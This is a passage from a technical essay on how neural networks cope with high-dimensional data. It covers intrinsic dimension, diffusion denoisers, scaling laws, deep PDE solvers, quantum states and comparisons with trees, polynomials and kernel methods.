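Reaching a typical error of 0.1 takes about $10^{2+k/r}$ samples at the earlier rate for low intrinsic dimension, $n^{-2r/(2r+k)}$. The next table applies this formula to Pope and colleagues' estimates, ignoring constants. The last column shows how many bounded derivatives the target would need for the actual training set to be large enough.

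| Images | Estimated $k$ | Training images | Samples needed if $r=2$ | Derivatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 to 13 | 60,000 | $3\times10^5$ to $3\times10^8$ | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 | 50,000 | $3\times10^8$ to $10^{15}$ | 4.8 to 9.6 |
| ImageNet | 26 to 43 | 1.2 million | $10^{15}$ to $3\times10^{23}$ | 6.4 to 10.5 |

If ImageNet filled all its 150,528 dimensions, the formula would give a required number of samples with more than 75,000 digits. Low intrinsic dimension removes nearly all of that, but the number required is still, at best, about a billion times the number of images in ImageNet. An error of 0.1 is a strict standard for classification, where the network only has to rank the right answer first. At an error of 0.3, the number required falls to between $7\times10^7$ and $2\times10^{12}$. A very smooth target would close the gap, but nobody has measured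 how smoothly the probability of "dog" varies from one photograph to the next.

Intrinsic dimension affects learning. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two dog breeds in pictures generated by BigGAN, and the networks needed more examples as the number of BigGAN inputs allowed to vary rose from 16 to 128. Resizing the pictures from 16 pixels across to 256 made little difference. Among datasets of real photographs, those with higher intrinsic dimension mostly needed more examples too. However, letting more inputs vary makes the dogs more varied in every respect, so the boundary between the breeds probably becomes more complicated as well.

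### Two networks and two sets of faces

Generating new photographs requires learning which images are likely, and this seems much harder than labeling them. The usual tool is a denoiser, a network trained to remove random noise from images. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and applies a denoiser many times, removing a little noise each time until a picture appears.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of denoisers on 80-by-80-pixel photographs of faces. The two denoisers in each pair had no training photographs in common. The researchers then had both generate a face from the same initial noise.

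When trained on up to 100 photographs each, the two networks reproduced pictures from their own training sets. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of those pictures. With 100,000, they generated nearly the same faces as each other, and these faces did not resemble any picture in either set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the same with photographs of bedrooms and with a second architecture, for which 20,000 bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels were enough.

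There are an enormous number of ways to interpolate between a hundred thousand points in 6,400 dimensions, yet both networks learned nearly the same one. They were trained on different photographs, so their agreement must come from the population of faces and the inductive bias they shared, acting together.

Two networks can agree and both be wrong, just as two programs that always return a grey square agree perfectly. The generated faces looked realistic, which is some evidence that the networks were right. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested networks on artificial images for which they knew how well the best possible denoiser would do. These tests also show what kind of bias the networks have.

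Near a given noisy image $y$, their trained denoisers behave like

$$f(y)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot y)\,e_i.$$

The network breaks the image into patterns $e_i$, which depend on the image itself, and multiplies each by a factor $\lambda_i$. A factor near 1 keeps the pattern, and a factor near 0 removes it. The patterns for faces were waves that ran along contours and across smooth regions. Patterns like these are close to the best possible for artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, and the networks' error on such images fell at nearly the optimal rate as the noise decreased.

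They did less well on images of a single disk. Five numbers describe such an image: two for the disk's position, one for its size, and one each for the brightness of the disk and the background. When the noise is weak, the best denoiser keeps five patterns and removes the noise in every other direction. The trained network found those five, but it also kept waves along the disk's edge and in the background, and it kept more of them as the noise got weaker. Even with 100,000 examples, it did not take full advantage of the set of images having only five dimensions. So its success on faces probably doesn't come from a general ability to find low-dimensional surfaces.

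Kadkhodaie and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, much as Ivan did with other images. The best possible denoiser would do exactly as well as before, since it could undo the shuffle first, but the trained network did much worse. The shuffle preserves all distances between images, and therefore their intrinsic dimension, so low dimension alone cannot explain how well these networks do on normal faces.

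All these denoisers were convolutional, and the waves may come from that design. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports the finding for convolutional networks but reports that transformers do not seem to share this bias. Since transformers also generate excellent images, waves along contours can't be the only bias that suits photographs.

A preliminary result suggests that images have local structure. Larger pictures of faces required more training images, but going from 80 to 160 pixels across added far fewer than going from 40 to 80. Kadkhodaie and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that once the coarse content of a picture is known, the fine detail depends mostly on nearby parts of the picture and takes less data to learn.

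### Dimension varies from picture to picture

In a follow-up, *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained networks to estimate the logarithm of an image's probability density directly. They used ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs gave nearly the same value for every image. Guth and colleagues point out that the networks could still share an error, but the networks' scores on new photographs were close to the best in the literature, so any shared error is probably small.

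From these densities they estimate that there are about $10^{5180}$ typical photographs of this size, out of $10^{9860}$ possible images. Photographs are extremely rare among images, but there are far too many of them for a simple 40-dimensional surface, because forty coordinates with a million settings each would give only $10^{240}$ pictures. Most of the difference presumably comes from fine texture and camera noise.

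A denoiser also provides a way to measure the dimension around a single image. If we add noise of variance $t$ to each pixel of an image $x$, the best denoiser can remove the noise that points away from the surface of likely images, but not the noise along it. What remains, divided by $t$, is the effective dimension:

$$k(x,t)=\frac1t\,\mathbb E\,\bigl|x-f(y)\bigr|^2.$$

For the disks at weak noise, this gives a dimension of 5. For photographs, Guth and colleagues found estimates from near zero to nearly the full 4,096, depending on the picture, over a wide range of noise levels. A picture of a small object on a blank background had a low dimension, while one full of dense texture had nearly the full dimension, even at fairly high noise. The estimates are less reliable at the lowest noise levels because the photographs have only 256 levels of brightness. Guth and colleagues conclude that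 the dimensions "remain too high to explain how the curse of dimensionality is avoided".

These figures depend on how good the trained network is. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* proves that the local dimension is a lower bound on a denoiser's training loss.

The results of Pope and colleagues and of Guth and colleagues may both be right, each at its own scale. Even among a million photographs, the nearest neighbour of a street scene is a different street scene, so distances between neighbours describe only the coarse layout of the set. The denoiser is also sensitive to texture. A label depends mostly on coarse content, so the smaller figures may be more relevant to classification. A generator must also get the texture right, and a single low-dimensional surface describes images poorly for that task.

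### Reading a dimension off a scaling law

We can also estimate the dimension indirectly. As networks and training sets grow, the error often falls as a power of $N$ or $n$ over several orders of magnitude, a pattern called a scaling law. If the curse of dimensionality acts through the intrinsic dimension, we should be able to infer $k$ from the exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the relation from a simple picture. A network with $N$ parameters divides a $k$-dimensional surface into about $N$ pieces, each of side $N^{-1/k}$. A ReLU network is linear on each piece, so it differs from a smooth target by about the square of the side. The squared error is then about

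$$\bigl(N^{-2/k}\bigr)^2=N^{-4/k}.$$

Near its minimum, the loss used for classification and text prediction also grows with the square of a small error. If the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, then $4/\alpha$ should equal $k$. Sharma and Kaplan compared $4/\alpha$ with $k$, which they measured from neighbour distances in trained networks, using the last layer before the output.

| Data | $4/\alpha$ | Measured $k$ |
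|---|---|---|
| Artificial target with 3 inputs | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Artificial target with 6 inputs | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 8 | about 8 |
| Text (GPT-2) | 53 | at least 90 |

The CIFAR-10 row combines an exponent and a dimension that other researchers measured on different networks. Sharma and Kaplan's own small networks also fitted the rule on CIFAR-10, but the power laws were less clear on three other image sets.

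Text does not fit, but its $\alpha$ is larger than $4/k$, which the theory allows because a target that is simpler than a typical function on its surface can be learned faster. The measured dimension of text also depended on the sample. It was about 7 for words from a single passage and 90 or more for words from many different passages. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a single number may not describe such data well.

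A low dimension in the last layer of a trained network cannot fully explain why the network learned successfully, because it is partly a result of that learning. By the last layer, the network has discarded most of the input.

The exponent is uncertain too. The value for text, 0.076, comes from a 2020 fit in which the loss falls towards zero. But nobody can predict the next word perfectly, so part of the loss never goes away. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues included a constant for this part and found an exponent of 0.34 for model size. That changes $4/\alpha$ from 53 to about 12. This is not a good way to measure the dimension of text, because the result depends so much on which curve one fits.

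### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

Several other mechanisms produce power laws. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney and colleagues, 2022) traces them to the data's spectrum, which lists how much the data vary in each direction, from the most variable to the least. Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often, and that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law. Liu and colleagues (2025) obtained power laws from the way networks store more features than they have dimensions, even when the data contained no power law. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws in networks trained on random walks on graphs, where the data also contained no power law. A power law alone is therefore weak evidence for any of these explanations.

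A stronger test is to predict the exponent from measurements of the data. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) do this for text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, using two measurements of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads.

The first measurement is how strongly two tokens depend on each other when they are $\ell$ positions apart. This correlation falls roughly as $\ell^{-\beta}$. In a training text of $n$ tokens, random variation in the counts is about $n^{-1/2}$, and it hides any weaker correlation. The model can therefore make use of earlier tokens only up to a distance of about

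$$\ell^*=n^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The second measurement is how much uncertainty about the next token remains when one knows the previous $\ell$ tokens. The part that more context could still remove falls as $\ell^{-\gamma}$. Substituting $\ell^*$ for $\ell$ gives the part of the loss that more data can remove:

$$n^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, $\beta=0.88$ and $\gamma=0.325$, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text should let a model look 3.7 times as far back and reduce this part of the loss by 35 per cent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on both collections, and the measured losses agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. The loss curves for different context lengths also almost coincided when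 they rescaled them using $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

This derivation does not use a dimension. Setting the two exponents equal to $4/k$ would give $k = 22$ and $k = 28$, but neither value is a number of coordinates in the calculation.

The derivation assumes that the model quickly learns to use all the text within reach, so that the only bottleneck is how far back it can reach. As this requires, the loss for contexts of up to 12 tokens fell faster than the overall rate. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which would suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the context grows. If they are right, the theory gives the exponent only for networks that avoid the curse, and how they avoid it still needs an explanation, such as the hierarchy in the random hierarchy model.

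The evidence also covers only small models. In these experiments $\ell^*$ reached a few tens of tokens, while large language models train on trillions of tokens and read 100,000 or more at once. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, so it is not fully independent of the networks whose performance it predicts, although quite different kinds of model gave similar values. The limit on distance also isn't absolute, since convolutional networks did better than the formula allows on artificial hierarchical data because they share weights across positions.

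### Telling dimension and composition apart

A problem can have both low intrinsic dimension and compositional structure, and Nagler and Langer argue against treating them as competing explanations. They also cite evidence that the hidden layers of trained networks concentrate on low-dimensional sets. The early steps of a calculation may produce this low dimension by discarding information that later steps do not use.

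The two views can still differ on how many samples a task requires, so an experiment could compare them. But the compositional view first has to specify which inputs belong together, or how many inputs the hardest step has. Danhofer and colleagues proved that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, so without such details, no measurement on photographs could count against the claim that their labels have this property.

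Shuffling pixels can't distinguish between the two views, because it changes neither the intrinsic dimension nor the steps of the composition. Sharma and Kaplan ran a better test with artificial targets, raising the dimension without making any single step harder. They added together two or three functions, each with its own three inputs, so the data had about six or nine dimensions. The value of $4/\alpha$ stayed near three, whereas it would have risen to six or nine if the total dimension determined the scaling law. When they added a function of three inputs to one of six, $4/\alpha$ was close to six. In both cases the hardest part of the sum set the exponent, as the theorems on composition predict.

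The same experiment would work with photographs. The input would be two unrelated pictures of digits side by side, and the network would have to output the sum of the digits. If one picture has 20 intrinsic dimensions, the pair has 40. With $r=2$, the formula for low intrinsic dimension requires about 4,000 times as many examples to halve the error on single pictures, and about four million times as many on pairs. If composition determines the rate, the factor for pairs should stay near 4,000, because reading each digit is no harder than before and adding them is easy. The sum is a better target than whether the sum is odd or even, because each digit is correlated with the sum, which gives training a partial signal.

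## How networks compare with other methods in high dimensions

Structure that makes a target easy for a network may make it just as easy for other methods. Researchers have compared networks with alternatives on differential equations, quantum states, smooth functions of many parameters and tables of data, and the results differ a good deal between fields.

### Following an equation along random paths

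Pricing a contract on 100 shares means solving a partial differential equation with 100 variables, one for each share price. Standard solvers need a grid, which is impossible with so many variables. *Solving High-Dimensional Partial Differential Equations Using Deep Learning* (Han, Jentzen and E, 2017) replaces the grid with simulated random paths.

Let $u(t,x)$ be the value of the contract at time $t$ when the prices are $x$. We know its value $g(x)$ at the final time $T$ and want its value today. If the equation is linear, the Feynman–Kac formula lets us simulate many random price paths that start at $x$ and average $g$ over their end points. This is Monte Carlo again, and it works in any dimension. But realistic effects, such as the risk that the issuer defaults, add a term $F$ that depends on $u$, so the average then contains the function we are trying to find.

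Han and colleagues follow $u$ along each path instead. Over a short time step $\Delta t$ with random push $\Delta W$,

$$u(t+\Delta t,\,X_{t+\Delta t})\;\approx\;u(t,X_t)-F\,\Delta t+z(t,X_t)\cdot\Delta W,$$

where $z$ is the slope of $u$, scaled by the size of the randomness. The unknowns are the value at the start and the slope at every later step. The method treats the starting value as one adjustable number and uses a small network for the slope at each time step. The formula then predicts a final value for every path, and training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and $g(X_T)$. The computer can simulate as many paths as it needs, so data never run out. After training, the adjustable number is the answer.

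With 100 variables and 20 time steps, the networks had about 650,000 weights in total. On a laptop, Han and colleagues reached an error of 0.17 per cent in under 6 minutes for a control problem, 0.30 per cent in 11 minutes for the Allen–Cahn equation from physics, and 0.46 per cent in 27 minutes for pricing a contract with default risk. Ignoring the default risk would have made the price 6 per cent too high. Each result is the value of $u$ at a single point, although a variant of the method covers a region.

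Physics-informed networks, which are trained to minimise the equation's residual, can also solve an equation across a region, but they run out of memory when it contains a second derivative for each of many variables. To avoid this, Hu, Shukla and colleagues (2023) update the weights using a random subset of these derivatives at each step, rescaled so that the update is right on average. In *Tackling the Curse of Dimensionality with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, they solved nonlinear equations with 100,000 variables in 12 hours on one graphics processor.

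### How hard are the test problems?

Han and colleagues measured their networks' errors on three problems against reference answers they obtained without networks. One answer came from an exact formula and the other two from specialised Monte Carlo methods. So other methods could already solve these problems, at least at a single point.

Some of the problems also have far fewer variables than they seem to. The Allen–Cahn test starts from $1/(2+0.4|x|^2)$, which depends only on the distance $\rho=|x|$ from the origin. The equation treats all directions alike, so the solution depends only on $\rho$ at later times too. Writing it as $v(t,\rho)$ gives

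$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial t}=\frac{\partial^2 v}{\partial\rho^2}+\frac{d-1}{\rho}\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial\rho}+v-v^3.$$

This equation has two variables for any $d$, and a classical solver handles it easily. The control problem has the same symmetry. A fourth test, which Han and colleagues used to study depth, has a solution that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. Even networks with no hidden layers, which can represent the slope only as a linear function of $x$, had an error of 2.3 per cent on this test, and using four hidden layers reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

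Such tests are still common. One solution in *Penalty-Free Natural Deep Ritz Method Based on de Rham Complex* (2026) is a sum of sines, each of one variable, and another depends on only two of its variables. In *Deep-Picard Iteration for Space-time Fractional Diffusion PDEs* (2026), the error did not grow with the dimension. The paper's explanation is that most random points in a high-dimensional ball lie near its boundary, where this solution is small. *Numerical solution of Poisson partial differential equations in high dimension* (2023) used waves along a single axis. Adding dimensions made the results worse when the wave was fast, but not when it was slow.

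Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural networks for solving high-dimensional parabolic partial differential equations*, chose a control problem without these symmetries. Its final cost is

$$g(x)=\log\frac{1+\sum_i\bigl[a_i(x_i-x_{i+1})^2+b_i\,x_{i+1}^2\bigr]}{2},$$

with random coefficients $a_i$ and $b_i$ between 0.5 and 1.5, so neighbouring variables interact. They compared four network methods, two of which replace derivatives with differences between randomly chosen nearby points. The table gives their relative errors. The last two rows are rough calculations from the exact solution and involve no training.

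| Method | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed, with sampled derivatives | 0.31% | 0.61% |
| Random paths (Han and colleagues) | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| Random differences, DeepMartNet | 1.35% | 0.31% |
| Random differences, Shotgun | 0.52% | 0.26% |
| Always answering $\log(3d)$ | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Replacing the random sum by its average | 0.5% | 0.04% |

The constant does so well because a sum of many terms varies little relative to its size. In the exact solution, the sum is about $6d$, and it varies between test points by about 8 per cent with 100 variables and 2.5 per cent with 1,000. Its logarithm is 5.7 with 100 variables and 8.0 with 1,000, so the logarithm varies by only 1.4 and 0.3 per cent. The formula in the last row adds 2 to each squared difference and 1 to each square, to allow for the randomness still to come. It is about as accurate as the better networks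 for 100 variables and at least six times more accurate than any of them for 1,000. Three of the networks clearly learned something about the solution in 100 dimensions, but the small errors in 1,000 dimensions are little evidence that the networks learned anything about it.

Zhang and colleagues also priced an option on the most expensive of 100 or 1,000 shares, with errors of 0.5 to 2 per cent. They point out that nobody has proved that a small residual along the simulated paths guarantees a good solution. According to *Integration Matters for Learning PDEs with Backward SDEs* (2025), physics-informed networks are not yet a reliable general-purpose solver for complex equations of this kind.

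When the solution is smooth, training the hidden units may be unnecessary. *HEATNETs* (2025) draws 10,000 units at random and fits only the weights in the final sum, by least squares. On one diffusion equation, the relative error was around $10^{-8}$ with 100 variables and between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ with 1,000. *Fast training of accurate physics-informed neural networks without gradient descent* (2024) also leaves the hidden units untrained, and attributes its best variant's accuracy on a 100-variable heat equation to the smoothness of the solution. *A derivative-free localized stochastic method for very high-dimensional semilinear parabolic PDEs* (2025) uses random sampling and local polynomial fits instead of a network. Its errors were below 1 per cent, and the computation it needed grew only mildly with the dimension.

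### Proofs that copy Monte Carlo

For some equations, we know that small networks can represent the solution in any dimension. Kolmogorov equations are linear equations that the Feynman–Kac formula solves, and the Black–Scholes equation for option prices is one of them. *A proof that artificial neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality* (2018) uses the fact that a Black–Scholes price path from $x$ ends at $Ax+B$, where $A$ and $B$ are random but do not depend on $x$. With $M$ simulated pairs,

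$$u(x)\approx\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}g(A_ix+B_i).$$

If a small network computes the payoff $g$, then $M$ copies side by side compute the whole sum. The error falls as $M^{-1/2}$ in every dimension, and as in Barron's proof, at least one draw must have an error no larger than the average. If the payoff is the lowest of 100 prices, one copy computes 99 pairwise minima, so 10,000 copies compute about a million. This many copies reduce the error to about 1 per cent of the payoff's spread.

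*A proof that deep artificial neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality* (2018) covers paths with a nonlinear drift. Its network has many layers because it reproduces the path one time step after another. In both proofs, the network is as good as Monte Carlo because it reproduces the Monte Carlo calculation. It is more convenient, since it can be evaluated at a new $x$ without another simulation.

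A Monte Carlo method was also ahead on nonlinear equations for a time. Multilevel Picard iteration starts with a crude guess for $u$, inserts it into the averaging formula to get a better one, and repeats. It uses most of its simulated paths on the early guesses, which take little computation to evaluate, and only a few on the later corrections, which take more computation but are small. According to *Numerical simulations for full history recursive multilevel Picard approximations* (2020), it was then the only method proven to avoid the curse of dimensionality for a broad class of nonlinear equations. It also clearly outperformed certain network methods in that paper. Like the original method of Han and colleagues, it gives the solution at only one point.

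Mathematicians have since proved that networks can approximate the solutions of many nonlinear equations too, with a number of parameters that grows at most polynomially in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. Han, Jentzen and E (2025) list these proofs in *A brief review of the Deep BSDE method*. But nobody has a complete proof that training finds such networks, even for equations with one variable.

In control problems, composition may be the useful structure. Wei Kang and Qi Gong proved in 2022 that moderately sized networks can approximate the best control if the system and its cost are compositions of well-behaved small functions. Their proof required the cost to curve upwards in every direction of the control. Grüne, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity and strict convexity for compositional neural networks in high-dimensional optimal control*, show that even a simple linear system can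 violate this condition if only its final position matters, because different sequences of control inputs can lead to the same position. For such cases they prove the weaker result that the network's control achieves nearly the lowest possible cost, though it may not resemble the best control.

### Quantum states

The state of $N$ quantum spins assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each of the $2^N$ combinations of up and down. For 100 spins, there are about $10^{30}$ amplitudes. Physicists usually want the ground state, which has the lowest energy, and the methods they use to find it rely on different assumptions about it.

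Tensor networks assume limited entanglement, which here means that distant parts of the system depend on each other only weakly. The simplest kind, a matrix product state, stores two $D\times D$ matrices for each spin, one for up and one for down, and computes the amplitude of a combination of spins by multiplying the matching matrices. With $D=100$, 100 spins take two million numbers. This works very well for chains, where the entanglement between the left and right halves usually stays small. On a square lattice, the boundary between the halves gets longer as the lattice widens, and $D$ typically has to grow exponentially with the width.

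Quantum Monte Carlo makes no such assumption. It estimates the energy as an average over random configurations, which works for very large systems as long as no weight is negative. For many systems of electrons, and for magnets in which the spins cannot satisfy all their interactions at once, positive and negative weights almost cancel, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

In 2017, Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer proposed using a network to compute the amplitudes. Their method estimates the energy from configurations drawn with probability proportional to the squared amplitude, and training lowers that energy. Squares are never negative, so the sampling avoids the cancellation problem, but the network has to learn the signs of the amplitudes. The method assumes that a short calculation gives each amplitude, which is true even of some highly entangled states that would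 require an enormous $D$.

In 2024, Ao Chen and Markus Heyl, and separately Riccardo Rende and colleagues, used deep networks to reach lower energies than earlier tensor-network calculations on a standard 10-by-10 lattice of spins with conflicting interactions. Lower energies are better results because no approximate state can have less energy than the ground state. Tensor networks are still the natural choice for chains, and few methods do better than Monte Carlo when all weights are positive.

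Electrons add the constraint that exchanging two of them must reverse the sign of the amplitude. In 2017, Han and colleagues could not apply their method to systems of electrons because of this constraint. By 2020, David Pfau and others had built it into networks by using determinants, which change sign when two columns are swapped. In their 2025 review, Han, Jentzen and E still list scalability and the computation required for training among the unsolved problems.

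### Smooth functions of many parameters

Engineers often want to know how the result of a simulation depends on its inputs, for example how the flow of water through rock depends on hundreds of numbers that describe the rock. Each sample requires a full simulation, so there may be only a few hundred samples. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2024) reviews what theory guarantees in this situation. It allows infinitely many inputs, and assumes that the function is extremely smooth and that later inputs tend to matter less.

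Their method looks for a polynomial with few terms. In 100 variables there are about $5\times10^{13}$ products of powers with total degree up to 10. If we require instead that the degrees in the separate variables, each increased by one, multiply to at most 11, only 202,301 remain. These still include the tenth power of any single variable, but they leave out products of many variables. The method then chooses the coefficients $c_\nu$ of a polynomial $p$ by minimising

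$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(p(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2}\;+\;\lambda\sum_\nu w_\nu|c_\nu|,$$

where the $y_i$ are the measured values and the weights $w_\nu$ are larger for more complicated terms. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero or close to it. The problem is convex, so there are no poor local minima, and the method needs no advance knowledge of which inputs matter.

If the influence of input number $i$ falls roughly as $1/i^2$, the root-mean-square error falls almost as fast as $n^{-3/2}$. Ten times as many samples then make the error about 30 times smaller, compared with about 3 times for an error that falls as $n^{-1/2}$. Adcock and colleagues also prove that no method can have a better exponent, even if the influence of each input is known. If important inputs could appear anywhere in the infinite list, no method could learn these functions at all.

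A network can match this guarantee, but only by computing the same polynomials. Adcock and colleagues fix the hidden layers to do this and train only the final weights. For 1,000 samples, their bound on the width of such a network is about $10^{39}$ units, and they say that using it instead of the polynomials has no benefit. For networks in which all layers are trained, the usual theory gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ at best.

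So the case for sparse polynomials is stronger on these functions, if the functions really are smooth. Polynomials do very badly on functions with jumps, and a network might do better there. Adcock and colleagues note that such functions are common in these simulations.

### Tables

A typical table has a row for each customer or patient and columns with unrelated meanings, such as age, postcode and blood pressure. For many years, boosted trees were usually the best method for such tables. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether the age is above 40, and predicts a fixed value at the end of each branch. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.

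Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared trees and networks on 45 tables in 2022, most of them with about 10,000 training rows, and the trees performed better. They then rotated the data, making each new column a mixture of all the old ones. Rotation loses no information, but the networks performed better on the rotated data. Trees had benefited from splitting on one meaningful column at a time, while an ordinary network has no initial bias toward the original columns. Trees also handle useless columns and sudden jumps in the target better than networks do.

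Networks have since caught up by learning from other tables. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published the second version of TabPFN, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It takes the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table together and predicts the missing labels without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in a few seconds than boosted trees did after four hours of tuning.

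On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables that Nick Erickson and colleagues started in June 2025, pretrained networks were best on small tables. Boosted trees remained strong, and ordinary networks caught up with the trees when given enough time and averaged over several models. Combining different kinds of model worked best. A later version of TabPFN, from November 2025, handled tables of up to 50,000 rows and clearly outperformed tuned trees. In early 2026, an open model called TabICLv2 overtook it on the same benchmark without any tuning. So trees no longer lead on small and medium tables, but the networks that replaced them owe their success to what they learned from other tables.

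### Kernel machines that learn features

An ordinary kernel method treats all directions of the input alike, and earlier sections showed how much this costs when only a few directions matter. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues asked whether a kernel method could learn the right directions without a network. Their recursive feature machine, published in 2024, measures similarity by

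$$K(x,x')=\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac1\ell\sqrt{(x-x')^{\mathsf T}M(x-x')}\Bigr),$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale and the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction counts. At first, $M$ gives all directions equal weight. The machine fits the data with this kernel to get a predictor $\hat f$, and then sets

$$M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\hat f(x_i)\,\nabla\hat f(x_i)^{\mathsf T}.$$

Directions in which the prediction changes quickly now get more weight. The machine refits the data with the new $M$ and repeats the cycle a few times.

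If the target is $g(u\cdot x)$, its gradient always points along $u$, so the ideal $M$ gives every other direction zero weight. Even a rough approximation to this $M$ helps. In the earlier example with 1,000 Gaussian inputs, the irrelevant directions contributed about 1,000 times as much to the squared distance between two samples as the relevant one. If $M$ reduces their weight to a ten-thousandth of what it was, they contribute only about a tenth as much as the relevant one.

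Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the weights in each layer of a trained network emphasise nearly the same directions as a matrix of this kind. Their recursive feature machine gave the best average results on a standard collection of 121 tables. In 2025, a version that first splits large tables into parts was the most accurate of 32 methods on 100 tables with numerical targets, ahead of boosted trees and the second version of TabPFN. In 2024, Neil Mallinar and colleagues reproduced grokking with a recursive feature machine, which learned modular addition with the same delayed improvement as a network and found the same kind of wave patterns.

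Libin Zhu and colleagues proved in 2025 that repeatedly reweighting the inputs of a kernel method by its derivatives lets it learn staircase-like polynomials efficiently. Feature learning therefore seems to be what matters on these problems, and a network is only one way to get it. But a single matrix $M$ can only stretch and mix the original inputs, so it cannot build an ear detector out of edge detectors that have to work anywhere in a photograph.

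### Images and text

Neural networks are now far more accurate on images than methods without learned layers. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the best entry with hand-designed features got five guesses per photograph and missed the right answer for 26 per cent of them. AlexNet, a convolutional network, missed it for 15 per cent, and networks have improved greatly since. The strongest kernel methods for images copy the structure of convolutional networks. In 2023, Ben Adlam and colleagues used such a kernel to reach about 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, after enlarging the training set 20-fold with altered copies of its images. Networks first trained on larger collections exceed 99 per cent.

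For text, the obvious alternative to a neural network is to count which tokens followed the same words in a large collection. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues (2024) indexed five trillion tokens so that a program can find the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the collection and look up what came next. This method correctly predicts the next token of human-written text 47 per cent of the time, which is impressive without any training. But it has no basis for a prediction once a text departs from everything in the collection, and it cannot hold a conversation or write a working program. Adding its predictions to those of a language model improved the model, so the two methods capture partly different information.

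### Gradients, hardware and reuse

Networks also benefit from practical advances that approximation theory leaves out. Makridakis attributes the rapid spread of machine learning in science mainly to computing advances such as automatic differentiation and faster hardware, and says that mathematicians still don't fully understand why the methods work. Automatic differentiation works backwards through a calculation to find the derivatives with respect to all the parameters, using only a few times as much computation as the calculation itself. Estimating them by changing one parameter at a time would take a million extra evaluations for a million parameters. Automatic differentiation makes large networks possible, but other methods can use it too if their formulas are differentiable.

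Parallel hardware gives networks a stronger advantage. Most of their computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics processors do very fast, and training needs only a small batch of examples at a time. A standard kernel method compares every pair of training examples. A million examples produce $10^{12}$ similarities, which take up four terabytes at 32 bits each, although approximations can reduce this.

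Learned features can also be reused on new tasks. Someone with a few hundred labelled medical images can take a network trained on millions of photographs, keep its hidden layers, and fit only the final weights by least squares. This fit is as simple as fitting a polynomial, and a kernel method can do it just as well once it has the features. A spline fitted to one function has no learned features to reuse on the next, because fitting doesn't change its basis functions.
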